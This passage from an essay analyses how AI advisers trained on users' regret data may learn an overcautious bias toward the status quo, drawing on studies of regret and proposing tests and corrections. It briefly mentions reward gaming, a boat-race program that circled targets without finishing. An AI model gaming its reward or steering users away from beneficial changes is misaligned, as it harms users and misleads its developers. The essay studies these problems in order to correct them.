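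For important decisions, getting heads rather than tails raised the share of people who had made a change six months later by 11.2 percentage points. Changing raised happiness by an estimated 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 points between the heads and tails groups. If the coin affected happiness only by getting about 11 in every 100 people to change, those 11 must have gained about 2.15 points on average to raise the whole group's average by 0.24.

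| Effect of making an important change | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness at two months (ten-point scale) | +0.55 | −0.42 to 1.52 |
| Happiness at six months (ten-point scale) | +2.15 | 0.88 to 3.43 |
| Thinks the decision was correct, at two months (0 to 1) | +0.46 | 0.29 to 0.62 |
| Would make the same decision again, at two months (0 to 1) | +0.29 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
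| Feels better off than at the toss, at six months (0 to 1) | +0.41 | 0.19 to 0.63 |

For important decisions, making a change because of the coin toss had no clear effect on people's happiness after two months, but they were happier after six. For less important decisions, changing had no clear effect on happiness at either date, though it still made people more likely to think they had decided correctly.

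The happiness results support premise 4, at least for people who can't make up their minds. But the answers about the decision itself are a problem for the rest of the argument. Asking people whether they would make the same choice again is close to asking whether they regret it. Premises 1 and 2 imply that people who made the change would report more regret, but they reported less. An adviser that had learned from these answers would have told undecided people to make the change.

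One explanation is that many of these people already had doubts about their job or partner. In the experiments on brands, too, customers with a bad first experience regretted staying more than switching. People may also have blamed themselves less because they had flipped a coin, but they had that excuse whichever way it landed.

For any one person, though, the early verdict was a poor predictor of how things turned out. Across all the questions, the correlation between thinking at two months that one had decided correctly and being happy at six months was only 0.10. Even when such answers correctly show which choice is better on average, an adviser can learn very little from them about which users it has helped.

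### Whom the result describes

Two decisions stand out, with estimated gains in happiness at six months of 5.2 points for quitting a job and 2.7 for ending a relationship. The coin changed only about 7% of decisions about quitting, so the confidence interval for the job estimate is wide, from 0.7 to 9.7. A true gain of five points is hard to believe when the average happiness rating was about seven out of ten. The estimates were about zero for going back to school and slightly negative for having a child, with wide margins of error. These results are better evidence for leaving an unsatisfying job or partner than for change in general.

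The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited most of them through Freakonomics, the popular economics series he co-wrote. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to consider letting a coin settle a major decision.

Many people didn't answer the later surveys. The six-month estimate for important decisions uses 2,874 responses from about 8,000 tosses, partly because the experiment ended before some surveys were due. The missing responses would distort the result if happy people were especially likely to answer after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt checked for this using friends' ratings of participants' happiness. Among people rated happier than average, 77% of those with heads and 75% of those with tails answered at six months. Among those rated less happy, the figures were 66% and 63%. The similar rates are reassuring, but each comes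 from only about 100 to 150 people, too few to rule out a moderate distortion.

Friends agreed that people who had made an important change were happier. There were too few friends to repeat the analysis of the coin's effect, so the main estimate depends on people's own reports. It also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by influencing whether people made the change. Someone who hoped for heads, got tails and stayed might have felt worse for being told to wait, which would make changing look better than it was.

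Finally, the estimate covers only people so torn that a coin could sway them. In theory, they should do about equally well whichever option they choose. If they do much better by changing, they had probably been demanding too much evidence before making a change. *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) reports Levitt's rule of thumb, which is to choose the change whenever you can't decide. Levitt added that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting." The experiment doesn't show that this is true of everyone, because contented workers had no reason to visit the site. But many people who ask an AI adviser whether to quit are presumably undecided too, so they may resemble Levitt's participants more than the general public does.

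### Regret after a week and after a lifetime

In early research on regret, people who judged two equally bad outcomes expected more regret from the one that followed an action. But when people looked back over their lives, they mostly regretted things they hadn't done. To explain this difference, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994) that actions cause more regret at first, while inactions cause more in the long run.

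In one of their studies, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of the act and the omission they most regretted from the past week, and then from their whole life. For the past week, 17 regretted the act more and 15 the omission. For their whole life, 5 regretted the act more and 27 the omission.

*A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* gives several reasons why regret over missed opportunities might outlast regret over actions. People do more to repair the actions they regret. A worker whose job change went badly can look for another job, and if nothing can be done, she works harder to make peace with it. People also often imagine that a missed opportunity would have turned out better than it really would have, and the fears that held them back seem weaker years later.

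Later studies provide stronger evidence that regret shifts toward omissions over time than that a large majority of people regret omissions more than actions. The replication found the shift among 2,600 visitors to a Chicago science museum, but only 49% of those asked about their whole lives were more troubled by an omission, compared with 84% in Ithaca. Many of the visitors may have been children or teenagers, who haven't had long to regret missed chances.

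Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 people online. Three showed the same pattern with smaller effects, but the one from the bus stops and laundromats did not. Yeung suggests this may be because two of the successful studies compared changing something with leaving it alone, while the unsuccessful one compared doing something with not doing it. If so, the shift over time is about changing or keeping the status quo, which is the choice a worker with a job offer faces. But people in the 1994 versions of such scenarios were judging how others would feel, so they may have been describing a common belief about regret rather than their own experience.

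Surveys suggest that people's regrets lean modestly toward omissions late in life. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, people described the greatest regret of their lives. These regrets were 22 years old on average, and 54% were omissions. Neuroscience News' *Why Regret Loses Its Sting as We Age* reports on 90 Americans aged 21 to 89. The older ones were more likely to name a missed chance as their most serious regret, even when the regret was recent.

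How long a company waits before asking about regret can therefore reverse the advice. Suppose that a tenth of the workers who stay find out what they missed, and that regret is 1.17 times as strong after a change, as in the brand ratings. At first, the expected regret is 4.7 for moving and 1.8 for staying. If regret about a failed move fades by 10% a year and regret about a missed chance doesn't fade, staying looks better for about nine years, and then moving does. If a quarter find out instead, moving looks better within the first year. These rates of fading are invented, but if regret about failed moves fades faster than regret about missed chances, an adviser that learned from early surveys would be more cautious than one that learned from late ones.

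Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, chose the late survey on purpose. In 1994, at 30, he was a senior vice president at a New York hedge fund and was thinking of leaving to sell books online. Fore (2026), in *Jeff Bezos used one simple question to decide whether to quit*, recounts how he imagined himself at 80, looking back and wanting as few regrets as possible. Until then he had been distracted by short-term costs such as giving up his annual bonus. "I knew that if I failed I wouldn't regret that," he said in 2001, but he thought that never having tried would haunt him every day. (The profile of him by the organization that interviewed him, Academy of Achievement's *Jeffrey P. Bezos*, prints the line as "I would regret that," which makes little sense with the rest of the sentence.)

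Bezos called this a "regret minimization framework," and it led him to give up a secure job. But following the rule can be as reckless as following minimax regret. If failing causes no regret and not trying causes a lot, the rule favors trying even when the chance of success is 1%. Bezos told his first investors that they had a 70% chance of losing everything. His parents put in $300,000, a large part of their life savings, but his rule counted only his own regrets. The story is also more popular because Amazon succeeded. Bezos credits luck for much of that success, and Fore reports that Bezos wants young people to go to college before they start a company.

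An 80-year-old's judgment may also be the wrong one to train on. If people come to exaggerate what they missed, an AI adviser trained on their regrets in old age would steer too many users into ventures that fail.

### When caution is right

The strongest reason for caution is that some losses can't be undone. Liverance (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Says Families Won't Need Two Paychecks in the AI Era*, calculates that a couple aged 59 and 58 would be about $630,000 worse off by 67 if the younger one quit now. They would lose retirement contributions and part of their public pension, and would have to pay for seven years of health insurance before Medicare, the public program for older Americans, begins. With $2 million saved, they might decide that the free time is worth it. But if they were surveyed six months after quitting, they would be enjoying the free time while most of the cost was still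 years away. Levitt's experiment has the same limitation, and only 120 of its tosses were about retiring.

When a choice is hard to reverse, it can also pay to wait. Suppose the worker's offer will stay open for a year, and by then she will know for certain whether the new job would suit her. If she waits, she moves only if it would, which is worth

0.6 × 30 = 18 units on average,

minus whatever the delay costs her. Moving now is worth 14, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than 4 units. If she could return to her old job after a failed move and lose only 2 units instead of 10, moving now would be worth 17.2, and waiting would be better only if it cost less than 0.8. Advice to wait and find out more is different from advice to stay, although an adviser's regret figures might not distinguish the two for years.

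Savings matter for a similar reason. In the example, she loses 10 units if the move fails, which assumes she can get by until she finds something else. For someone with no savings, a few months without pay could mean losing their home. Staying becomes the better choice once the loss from a failed move exceeds 45 units.

An adviser often won't know whether a user has savings. Suppose failure means a loss of 10 units for people with savings and 100 for people without. Telling everyone to stay is then better than telling everyone to move only if more than 39% of users have no savings. Asking each user is better than either, since the adviser can then tell those with savings to move and the rest to stay.

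A default may be a good choice because someone who understood the problem chose it. An employer that automatically enrolls new staff in a pension fund may have taken expert advice about which fund suits most of them, and an employee who does nothing benefits from that advice. But other defaults suit the company that set them, and even a sensible default may not suit many of the people who keep it, as with Dutch health insurance.

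Conventions can carry information too. Suppose the worker learns that three colleagues turned down jobs at the same firm, and that each judges firms correctly two times out of three. If they judged independently, each refusal halves the odds that the firm is a good one. The odds fall from 3:2 to 3:16, which is about a 16% chance of success. Moving is now worth −3.7 units on average, so she should stay.

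If two of the colleagues copied the first, an adviser can learn only from the first one's judgment. The chance of success is then 43%, and moving is still worth +7.1. If all three refused because they feared regretting a change, their refusals are not evidence about the firm.

None of these reasons for caution requires an adviser to minimize regret. The risk of losing a home, getting a smaller pension or ending up with a bad employer lowers a choice's expected welfare, so an adviser that estimated welfare well would already account for it. Favoring options people regret less adds more caution, even for users who have savings and good information and can reverse their choice. This might still be a useful rough correction for an adviser that tends to overlook rare disasters, but only where staying put is the safer option.

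### When regret itself is the harm

A defender of the cautious adviser can reply that regret hurts, so it lowers welfare too. The worker's average gain of 14 units from moving doesn't include that pain, so she may be better off staying.

The job example shows how much pain this would take. If staying never causes any regret, and a failed move, which has a 40% chance, causes regret worth r units of welfare, staying is better when

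0.4 × r > 14,

which means when r is more than 35. The regret would have to be three and a half times as bad as the failed move itself, which costs her 10. It would even have to outweigh the 30 units that a successful move would bring.

A worker who stays can usually still regret it. Suppose each unit of shortfall she knows about causes the same pain whether she moved or stayed. The table gives the pain per unit that would make staying better, first under this assumption and then with regret 1.17 times as strong after a move.

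| Chance that a worker who stays learns what she missed | Pain per unit needed, if regret is equal | Pain per unit needed, if regret is 1.17 times as strong after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 35 | 13 |
| 25% | No amount is enough | 78 |

The New York auction bids implied that missing a dollar of profit hurts as much as losing $1.23, which gives a rough figure to compare with these. At that rate, moving would still be about 9 units better, even if staying caused no regret. The true rate may be lower, since the larger study in Prague didn't find the effect. Regret about a career probably lasts longer than regret about an auction, but it would have to hurt about three times as much per unit lost to make staying the better choice.

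Not knowing what one missed can also be painful. PsyPost (2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose whom to hire and then rated their regret. Those who couldn't see the rejected candidate's true ability felt more regret than those who could, which is the opposite of what premise 1 predicts. People may imagine that an option they rejected was better than it was. The participants rated an artificial decision soon after making it, so the effect may not last. Still, it seems doubtful that staying is painless, which is the most favorable assumption for the reply.

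It is also unclear how much long-lasting regrets hurt. Gilovich and Medvec thought that the pain of a missed chance lingers, while Kahneman thought that such regrets are mostly wistful and not very troubling. The three then studied the question together and agreed on much of it. They found that regretted acts mainly caused "hot" emotions such as anger. In *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets*, regrets about omissions were slightly less intense than regrets about acts. In the study reported by Neuroscience News, older adults also felt less anger and frustration about their long-term regrets than younger adults did.

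If Kahneman was right, people's regrets about missed chances do them little harm but may still be evidence of a large loss. A woman of 80 who thinks fondly of the job she turned down isn't suffering much, yet she may have missed 30 units of welfare. An adviser that counted only her pain would ignore most of the information in her regret.

The reply also leaves out rejoicing, the pleasure of having chosen well. If the move succeeds 60% of the time and success brings 10 units of rejoicing, the worker gains another 6 units on average. The regret after a failed move would then have to exceed 50 units, instead of 35, for the cautious choice to leave the worker better off. The defender's reasoning also implies that hiding a better option from users could count as helping them, which few would accept.

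Regret can still reasonably decide a close call. If the move had a 30% chance of success, it would gain the worker only 2 units on average. Regret that took away another 0.29 units for each unit lost would cancel that gain, provided that she would not regret staying. A worker who knows that she dwells on her mistakes could fairly ask an adviser to take her likely regret into account.

The people in Levitt's coin-toss experiment faced close decisions, or thought they did. Their happiness ratings at six months already reflected any regret they felt. Even so, those who had made an important change because of the coin were happier.

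## Ways to use regret without the tilt

Developers can learn things about people's lives from their regrets that they can't easily learn elsewhere, even though records of regret contain more actions that failed than chances that were missed. A developer could correct for this imbalance before training on the records, or keep regret out of the reward and use it for something else.

### Asking people who stayed

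To make feedback less one-sided, the company could send the same survey to everyone who asked for advice, whatever they decided, and tell them how the other option would probably have turned out. A worker who turned down the offer would read that about 60 in 100 people who take such jobs end up better off. She would then say whether she would make the same decision again.

Suppose that without this forecast, only a fifth of the workers who stay would learn how the move would have gone. Staying then has an expected regret of 0.2 × 18 = 3.6, compared with 4 for moving, so an adviser that minimizes regret recommends staying. If all the workers who stay read the forecast and compare their lives with the average result of moving, the expected regret of staying rises to 14, and the adviser recommends moving.

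Someone other than the adviser has to make the forecast, as in the hindsight simulations, so that the adviser can't understate what people missed. The forecast would also rely mostly on people who moved, so it would be too optimistic about moving if they were better suited to it than those who stayed.

Even an accurate forecast causes regret that people might never have felt. Telling 1,000 workers what they missed would confront them with 14,000 units of lost welfare. If a unit of regret hurt as much as losing a unit of welfare, offsetting that harm would require about 1,000 later workers to move instead of staying. A popular adviser would soon reach that number, but the people who benefit wouldn't be the ones who suffered. The company should therefore ask only volunteers, though volunteers may be people who don't dwell on their mistakes. Asking successful movers how glad they are hurts nobody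 and shows how much a good move is worth.

### Correcting for the extra regret of a change

The company could instead leave people uninformed and correct its own figures. Suppose a shortfall causes one and a half times as much regret after moving as after staying (k = 1.5), and a fifth of the workers who stay find out what they missed (q = 0.2). The company would divide the regret from moving by k and the regret from staying by q to correct for both effects.

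| Correction | Expected regret from moving | Expected regret from staying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.6 | Stay |
| For extra regret after a change only | 4 | 3.6 | Stay |
| For hidden losses only | 6 | 18 | Move |
| For both | 4 | 18 | Move |

Hidden losses matter more here. The company could estimate q by asking a sample of workers who stayed what they have heard about the job they turned down. Estimating k is harder because it requires cases where people lost the same amount and differed only in whether they had changed something. In the brand experiments, k was above 1 unless the first experience had been bad, so a single correction for all users would be wrong for many of them.

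A mistaken correction can make the adviser reckless. If the move had only a 20% chance of success, its expected regret would be 8, against 6 for staying, so staying would be right. The uncorrected figures would be 12 for moving and 1.2 for staying. If the company wrongly believed that only a tenth of those who stayed found out, it would correct these to 8 for moving and 12 for staying, and the adviser would recommend a job that leaves people 2 units worse off on average.

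Telling a model that its data are unreliable doesn't replace calculating how much to discount them. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models the profiles of real American households and asked how much of their savings should be in stocks. When the prompt warned that people's answers about risk are not very reliable, the models recommended 22% in stocks instead of 4% to clients who had said they would take no risk. Bakshi and colleagues advise developers who want to discount such answers to do so in a separate calculation that people can check.

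The correction leaves out the pain of the extra regret, but staying would be the better choice only if a unit of regret hurt nearly six times as much as losing a unit of welfare.

### Asking again years later

Asking again after one, five and ten years would catch more of the missed chances that early surveys overlook.

Early and late measures can diverge within a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user with ones that avoided it. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood more during conversations, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank with repeated use, and people's psychosocial health didn't improve.

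Waiting has drawbacks. By the time of a ten-year survey, the model that gave the advice will be long out of service, and the job market may have changed.

Many people will also have stopped answering. The company can estimate what it is missing by paying a random sample of them to reply. Suppose 30% of movers answer after five years, and 20% of those regret moving. If half of the paid sample regrets it, the estimate for all movers is

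0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%,

about twice the figure from those who answered unprompted.

The person who answers a survey may also no longer want what they wanted when they chose, and better surveys can't solve that problem. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives the example of someone who loves parties, has a child and comes to prefer evenings at home. If this parent has no regrets, the choice may have been good, or it may have changed the standard by which they judge it. The same person might have had no regrets without a child either. Villiger notes that decision theory doesn't settle how much weight present and future preferences should get.

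### Suggesting an option at random

Levitt's coin toss avoided many of these difficulties because chance influenced who made a change. An adviser could similarly suggest one of the options at random to undecided users who agree to take part, and the company could later compare the welfare of the two groups. The comparison wouldn't use regret, so neither hidden losses nor extra regret after a change could distort it.

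Researchers already run trials of AI advice on this scale. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship, and reported what they had done with the advice. A trial of career advice would have to last much longer.

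It might also have to be much larger, because many people will ignore a random suggestion. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, a trial needs roughly

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation of the ratings / gap between the groups)².

Suppose welfare ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and making the change raises them by 1 point. If the suggestion affects one decision in ten, the gap between the groups is 0.1 points and each group needs about 6,400 people. If it affects four in ten, the gap is 0.4 points and each group needs only 400. A company therefore has a reason to make its suggestions persuasive, which is hard to justify when they are chosen at random and concern someone's marriage or career.

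The adviser should at least tell users it is choosing at random, and exclude anyone for whom one option looks clearly better or a mistake would be ruinous. The results, like Levitt's, would then apply mainly to close decisions.

### Treating regret as a warning

A company could also train the adviser on other measures of welfare, such as people's health, finances and satisfaction with life, and use regret only to decide which advice to review. The adviser would then gain nothing from telling everyone to stay, because reducing regret would earn no reward.

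The expected number of regrets depends on the adviser's forecasts. If it tells 1,000 workers that a move has a 60% chance of success and they all move, about 400 should regret it. Random variation will usually leave the number between about 370 and 430. If 460 report regret, the forecasts may be too optimistic. If only 300 do, the forecasts may be too pessimistic, in which case the adviser has probably talked other workers out of good moves. Or the adviser may be persuading unlucky movers that they lost nothing.

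Users can help separate bad luck from bad advice. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, suggest that after a bad result an AI could tell its user, "This outcome had a 20% chance of happening," and ask whether it should keep making such decisions. They expect the answer to reveal more about the user's attitude to risk than a rating of the outcome would. An unlucky mover might well answer yes, even though she wishes she had stayed.

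Reviewers who relied only on complaints would still see mostly failed moves. If a fifth of missed chances came to light, they would see about 400 unlucky movers for every 120 people who regret staying, so they should also examine a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

The main difficulty is finding a better goal. Developers can't observe welfare directly, and an AI may learn to exploit whatever measure they use instead. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a program that never finished the boat race it was supposed to win, because circling through targets along the course earned more points.

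### Following the user's own attitude to risk

An adviser that learns from everyone's regrets may be too cautious for some users and too bold for others. It could instead ask each user how much risk they want to take. The regrets would still be lopsided, but they would no longer determine how much risk is acceptable. Asking about risk directly also keeps a dislike of risk separate from a dislike of change.

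Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to match an AI's attitude to risk to its user's. A proxy imitates the user's attitude, as a good personal assistant would. With an off-the-shelf tool, developers set several levels of risk and the user picks one, as people do with pension funds. In one illustration, a conservative portfolio turned $10,000 into about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, and its largest loss was 14%. An aggressive one reached about $892,000 but at one point lost 44%.

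They lean toward the off-the-shelf tool because attitudes to risk are hard to measure precisely. They propose having users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then sorting them into five broad groups. For an international flight, the most cautious group would get to the airport six hours early and the boldest group one hour early.

People's answers to even a simple question can be unstable. Bakshi and colleagues found that 41% of people in a national survey answered a question about financial risk differently two years later. When only that answer changed in a profile, the models changed their recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. In a scripted test, when the model asked a follow-up question and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the recommendation moved by only 1.9 points, compared with 33.5 when the model didn't ask. If the client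 confirmed the change, the model still adjusted its advice.

Some users won't state an attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone choosing for a person whose attitude is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a carpool driver needs everyone's permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to make everyone late by getting the seatbelts repaired. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle protects people from losses but ignores the harm of missing a gain. If AI advisers followed it by default, they would favor low-variance options even if nobody had trained them on regret.

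Models also have their own attitudes to risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested on a portfolio task were risk-averse, though to different degrees. Sun and colleagues point out that the narrow range of attitudes they found leaves very cautious and very bold people without a model that closely matches them. Offering a full range would take further training, which Buchanan and Foster showed can give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

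A user's stated attitude to risk may already include anticipated regret. Someone might avoid risk because she can't afford a loss, because uncertainty makes her anxious or because she expects to blame herself. If the adviser follows her stated attitude and also adjusts for regret, it may count the same feeling twice. Suppose the move has a 30% chance of success, with an expected gain of 9 and an expected loss of 7. If she says losses weigh 1.25 times as much as gains, the loss counts as 8.75 and she should still move. If the adviser multiplies by 1.25 again to allow for regret, the loss counts as about 10.9 and it tells her to stay.

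The adviser could distinguish fear of regret from dislike of risk by asking her whether she would choose differently if she were never going to hear how the other job turned out. Not hearing shouldn't matter to someone who only dislikes risk, but it could matter a good deal to someone who fears regret.

### Judging how the decision was reached

Because results depend partly on luck, a company could reward an adviser for how well it helps people decide. A failed move would then not count against the adviser if its forecasts were honest and the user had considered the alternatives.

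Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft guidance, which its author calls very tentative. Under the draft, an AI should ask whether a decision deserves more time, information or outside help, point out options the user has missed, and mention biases that could affect anyone in the same position. Before questioning how the user has framed a problem, it should consider whether the user would be thankful "either now or in hindsight."

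In one of Forethought's examples, a product manager at the bank Monzo feels an "itch" to do something else, perhaps start a company. The model reply includes other possibilities, such as joining a young company or consulting part-time, and a question about what is causing the itch. Rewarding an adviser for adding good options would also counter its incentive to leave out the ones that users might later regret missing.

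How an AI can best help depends on the kind of choice. In what Villiger calls an easy choice, the user can in principle rank the options, and an AI can help by finding facts and estimating probabilities. In a hard choice, such as whether to become a physician or a philosopher, one option may be neither better nor worse than the other, nor equally good. The user then has to commit to one for their own reasons, and talking with an AI may help them find those reasons. In a transformative choice, such as whether to have a child, people can't know beforehand what the experience will be worth to them, and Villiger argues that an AI can't tell them.

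An AI also can't always detect these distinctions from behavior. Someone who commits to tennis over soccer will keep playing tennis, just like someone who preferred it all along, so an AI that sees only their choices can't tell them apart. Regret isn't a reliable sign of a mistake either. A philosopher may sometimes wish she had become a doctor even though her choice wasn't a mistake, but an adviser that minimizes regret would steer others away from that choice.

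Judging the process can also bring the tilt back, because asking for more reflection leaves the status quo in place in the meantime. If the job offer expires on Friday, advising the user to spend a month gathering information amounts to advising them to stay. The user's gratitude is also an unreliable guide, since a worker may be grateful for years to an adviser that talked her out of a good move.

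### Moving the label "current"

A company can test the result of any of these methods with pairs of cases that differ only in which option is labeled the status quo. Suppose an adviser reads about jobs A and B, including the chances of various outcomes and the cost of moving. In one version, the user works at A and has an offer from B. In the other, the user works at B and has an offer from A, and everything else is the same. An adviser that goes by the outcomes recommends the same job both times, while one that favors the status quo tends to recommend whichever job the user already has.

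In other pairs, the company could move the word "usual" from one job to the other, or change which job the user gets by doing nothing. It could then see which kind of caution the adviser has learned. It would need to test variance separately, because changing the variance changes the outcomes themselves.

The test has to rule out simpler explanations, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to choose among options that were all acceptable, and found that the models chose the first one listed more often than expected in 265 of 711 comparisons. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answering in English tended to say "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Each case should therefore appear with the jobs in both orders, and any yes-or-no question in both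 wordings.

Invented results for one adviser could look like this:

| User's current job | Job listed first | Share of answers that recommend job A |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 74% |
| A | B | 66% |
| B | A | 44% |
| B | B | 36% |

On average, the adviser recommends A 70% of the time when A is the current job and 40% when B is, so the label moves its advice by 30 percentage points. The order of the jobs moves it by 8 points. The company should also ask the adviser each question several times to see how much its answers vary by chance.

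Even a good adviser might treat the two versions a little differently, because people usually know more about their current job than about an offer. So the descriptions should state that the figures for both jobs are equally reliable. A third version, in which the user is unemployed and has offers from both firms, would show which job the adviser prefers when neither is the current one.

The company has to present both versions itself, because when Lee and colleagues asked models to imagine the reversed case before answering, the models chose inaction more often in both versions. Warning models about bias can also make their answers worse. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts meant to counter a group of judgment biases that includes status quo bias, and all three models became slightly less accurate.

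A correction can also go too far. An adviser that always recommends the offer is as inconsistent as one that always recommends the current job, so the company should count both kinds of error. It should run the test before and after training on regret. If the label moved the advice by 10 points before training and by 30 afterward, training would account for the other 20. The company could then repeat the test with corrected regrets to see how much of that increase disappears.
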